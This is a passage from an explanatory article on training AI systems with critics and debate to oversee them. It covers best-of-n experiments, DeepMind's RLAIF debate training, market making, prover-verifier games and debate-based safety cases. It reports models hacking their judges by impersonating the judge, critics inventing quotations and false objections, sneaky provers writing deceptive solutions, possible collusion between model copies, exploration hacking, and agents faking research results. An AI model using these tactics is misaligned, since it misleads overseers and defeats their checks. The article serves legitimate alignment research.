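(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above *r*, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With *N* = 50 and *n* = 10, the top answer has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% for a random draw, and the bottom 25 answers together have a 0.1% chance. A larger *n* stands for more training.

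The formula let the researchers change the pressure on either side without generating any new text:

1. They ranked the critiques of each answer by how much damage they did, and used the formula to calculate the judge's average score under a best-of-*m* critic.
2. They ranked the answers by those averages.
3. They used the formula again to find how often a best-of-*n* proposer would pick each answer.
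4. They added up the chances of the correct answers, which gave the proposer's accuracy.

A version with rebuttals added 20 replies to every critique. That took about 52,500 model calls per question and cost about $500.

Selecting answers by the judge's score alone raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench and Lean, it led to judge hacking, where the judge's approval rose but accuracy fell. Adding a critic reduced the hacking on both, lowering the judge's approval and raising accuracy. Optimising the critic by selecting for the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference.

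Rebuttals raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and the grid puzzles. On Lean, they lowered accuracy and the proposer won more often. The researchers also gave the proposer extra thinking, equal in length to the debate, to check whether it only needed more text. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and the puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on Lean. The broad pattern held with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet sometimes solved.

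A follow-up comment on the study offers a partial explanation for the result on critics. Extra critiques can make the average of the judge's opinion steadier or supply a more damaging worst case. Averaging helped a lot, but picking the worst case added little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. A random critic was also enough in the game with three programs.

The experiment could also have missed a real benefit. Stricter selection from a fixed pool leaves fewer critiques, so the estimates get noisier just as the effect should get larger. The optimised critic did help on five of ten programming questions, mainly because the stronger critiques included an input on which the program failed.

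One of these cases shows which critiques selection rewards. A counter starts at the centre of a tree with *N* arms of length *M* and moves at random, and the program has to calculate the expected number of moves until it has visited every point. The proposer had guessed the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1) from a single sample. For two arms of length 1, this gives 6. In a weak critique, the critic also got 6 but called the match accidental, and the judge remained 59% confident in the program. In a strong critique, the critic got 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

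Arcadia Alignment counts the strong critique as a success, but the critique got its own sum wrong. The correct value is 5. The first move takes the counter to one end, and each two-move trip back to the centre and out again has a half chance of reaching the other end, so the counter needs two such trips on average, or four more moves. The program does fail on this input, so the judge was right to reject it. But the critique persuaded the judge completely, and a judge limited to one word had no way to check the sum.

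The study has other limits:

- Selection works on one question at a time, so it can't produce a trick that the proposer learns on some questions and uses on all of them.
- The debaters had no hidden reasoning. Critics often raised several objections in public and then withdrew them, which may have made the judge distrust the one that was right.
- The critic's instructions forbade it to concede, and the researchers did not test how much the results depended on such prompts.

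### Reinforcement learning against a critic

In August 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported results from training a model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the ratings. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts approved the solution, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

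Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Its approval kept rising while accuracy fell.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap:

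(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

A two-point gain is small, but accuracy didn't decline later. That matters more, because a developer who has no true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there.

In the team's preliminary experiments, training with a critic that did not learn worked no better than training with no critic. This result may be compatible with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an unoptimised critic is enough, although the two seem to conflict. In best-of-N selection, the proposer's answers come from a fixed pool, whereas in reinforcement learning the proposer can learn to produce more of what a fixed critic misses. The tasks and models also differed, and the paper gives few details of the fixed critics.

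Rebuttals didn't help the normal judge. The team then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. A critique helped this weaker judge, and adding a rebuttal raised its accuracy almost to the level that the normal judge reached with a critique alone. Elasky and colleagues, who prompted their models without training them, had found that rebuttals made almost no difference. Rebuttals may matter more when the proposer is trained against a judge that can't check much for itself.

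In another experiment, the team showed the judge two solutions, without arguments, and rewarded the one the judge preferred. The proposer learned to hack this judge faster than it learned to hack a judge that assessed a single solution.

### Persuasive false critiques

DeepMind's critic also learned to mislead. Its standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that change the answer. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. It complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. Against the weakened judge, it routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and these tactics easily swayed the judge.

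When critiques had no length limit, the critic won almost every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The team therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The team believes that critics will learn to hack the judge unless something restrains them. The drawback of a word limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

In the post announcing *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team argues that a lying critic is acceptable because developers discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. The critic can therefore act like a defence lawyer, who argues the case regardless of guilt.

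This is reasonable as long as false objections do not hurt right answers more than wrong ones, and some evidence suggests that they often don't. When the team told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as before. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also describes a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics, in which the proposer became more accurate even as the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. But the argument doesn't apply if someone wants to keep the critic, for example to review code for people.

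An alternative is to reward the critic for leading the judge to the true verdict, which requires known answers. In a side experiment, the team tried this against a proposer that did not learn, and the critic improved slowly. When the team rewarded the critic only for giving the right verdict itself, it learned to do so reasonably well. Convincing the judge was harder, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or because it tended to stick to its initial verdict.

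### Other ways to set up the contest

The proposer and critic in these experiments have fixed aims, and the judge never learns. Other designs change one or both of these features.

| Design | What the adversary earns a reward for | Does the judge learn? | Does training need true answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer and critic | Getting the judge to reject the answer | No | No |
| Market making | Moving the judge's opinion away from a forecast | No, but the forecaster does | No |
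| Prover-verifier game | Writing wrong solutions that the verifier accepts | Yes, in every round | Yes |
| Self-play in two-answer debate | Getting the judge to prefer its assigned answer | No | No |

**Market making.** *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes an adversary that isn't assigned a side to argue. One model forecasts what a human judge will think of a claim at the end of the procedure. The adversary then writes whatever will move the judge furthest from that forecast. The two models repeat these steps until the forecast stops changing. The developer then keeps the forecaster and discards the adversary.

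Suppose the forecast puts the judge's confidence in a faulty program at 70%. An adversary that shows a failing input might lower it to 10%, a change of 60 points. If the forecast for a sound program is 20%, attacking it further might lower confidence to 10%, but a good defence might raise it to 90%, so the adversary does better by defending the program. A critic rewarded only for rejections would attack in both cases. A false objection also has less lasting value for the adversary than for such a critic, because the adversary can earn its next reward by exposing the error.

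The adversary must optimize only for the current step. If it planned ahead, it could release its information in small pieces and collect a reward for each. Hubinger considers this requirement an advantage, because checking that a model doesn't plan across steps at all should be easier than checking how far ahead it plans.

A commenter on the proposal objected that in market making the judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments shown, whereas in debate the judge only has to compare two arguments at each step. If a judge can add only two numbers at a time, debaters could settle the sum of a million numbers in about 20 steps, using the same halving method as in the prime-counting example. Market making would need on the order of a million steps. The adversary could shorten this by citing the forecaster's totals for each half, but the judge would then have to trust unchecked totals.

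Holmes built a small version in 2024 (*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*) and found that open models could play both roles. This version left out the training steps, so it could not test whether the incentives work. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies the idea to groups of models that buy and sell claims until the prices settle.

**Prover-verifier games.** A judge that is never retrained can make the same mistake throughout training. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) retrained its judge, a small verifier model, in every round. The verifier first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones on school mathematics problems with known answers. A larger model then learned to write solutions that the verifier accepted, correct ones in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The next verifier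 trained on solutions from both roles.

The sneaky role produces faulty answers instead of finding faults as a critic does, and the verifier never reads a critique. But these answers could help train a critic, because their errors became subtler in later rounds.

The verifiers also became harder to fool. Attackers could exploit a verifier that had a thousandth of the prover's computing power until the fourth round. When the verifier had a hundredth, they found no exploits after the initial round within the training they were allowed.

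As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately, although the second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, but people found that model's solutions hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues call the drop in accuracy a legibility tax. A bigger obstacle is that the method relies on known answers, because critics are meant for tasks where nobody knows the answer.

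*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a small Llama 3 model to argue for assigned answers to questions about stories the judge could not read. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in its side. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant the same way made it more persuasive but did not improve the judge's accuracy.

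After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultant appeared to quote less and repeated itself more. The debaters' skills also carried over to a second judge much better than the consultants' did. Training against an opponent therefore seems to discourage tricks that work on only one judge.

However, the debaters' replies to each other added little to the judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading arguments from two consultants who never saw each other's. DeepMind's critic, by contrast, can only respond to the proposer. As in the earlier reading experiments, the debaters had text that the judge lacked, so the result may not apply to a judge who can see all of it.

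### Blind spots that proposer and critic share

A critic can't penalise a flaw it doesn't detect, so such flaws make up a larger share of those left after training. Suppose 30 of a proposer's 100 answers are wrong. The critic can detect 20 of these, but the other ten come from an error that both models make. If training removes 18 of the 20, the error rate falls from 30% to 12%. However, the critic can now detect only two of the remaining 12 wrong answers, so its detection rate falls from 67% to 17%. Testing the critic only on answers from before training would therefore greatly overstate its ability to detect the errors that remain afterwards.

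This is a concern for current experiments because Elasky and colleagues, Arcadia Alignment and DeepMind all used the same model as proposer and critic. One of Arcadia Alignment's programming questions comes close to showing a limit shared by the proposer and critic. The proposer's program searched for the cheapest mix of machines with a method that can fail when costs rise in steps. The strongest critique identified this weakness, but the method found the right cost in both of the critique's worked examples. Selecting more strongly for damaging critiques made the proposer less accurate on this question.

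In the prover-verifier games, a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, but they could not rule out poor training settings as the cause. Related evidence from outside training comes from *FindTheFlaws*, in which GPT-4 planted bugs that it then failed to notice.

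DeepMind's side experiment showed that its model could learn to recognise wrong solutions when given the true answers. Some of the flaws an ordinary critic misses may therefore be ones it could learn to catch, not blind spots. None of these studies measures how many. A direct test would train the same proposer against a critic from its own model family and, separately, against one from another family, then compare which errors remain.

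Two copies of one model might also cooperate instead of competing. DeepMind's team says debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win. The team therefore proposes starting with models that do not yet collude, and expects debate to work poorly as a check on models that may already be misaligned.

### What a safety case needs from this training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI sketched one that relies on debate. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, doing what would take people one to two weeks. The argument has four claims:

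1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither side could do much better with any other strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the fraction small.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The first claim is hard to establish because a model might avoid trying certain strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. A critic could, for example, withhold its best objections. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking and says that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably. One suggested check on the proposer is to train the critic further while keeping the proposer fixed. If the proposer's reward barely falls, that is evidence that the proposer wasn't withholding better strategies.

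DeepMind did something similar on a small scale by matching proposers against critics from different points in training. The proposer seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and the critic about 25% of the way through. This is evidence that training had settled, but it may have settled on a poor strategy for both sides.

The second claim requires a debate protocol that obfuscated arguments can't defeat, and judges without consistent biases. A judge's random mistakes should average out over training, but models can learn to exploit a consistent bias, as DeepMind's did with long critiques. At its best, DeepMind's proposer still got about a quarter of the mathematics problems wrong. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so that would count as an error rate of about 25%.

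For the fourth claim, the sketch assumes that every error is a harmful action, possibly coordinated with the others. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions with a 1% error rate, the company has to show that ten such actions could not cause a disaster. If a single mistake could cause one, the argument fails, and the company would need stronger guarantees about how the agent behaves outside training.

Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers have mostly used it to justify deploying a finished system.
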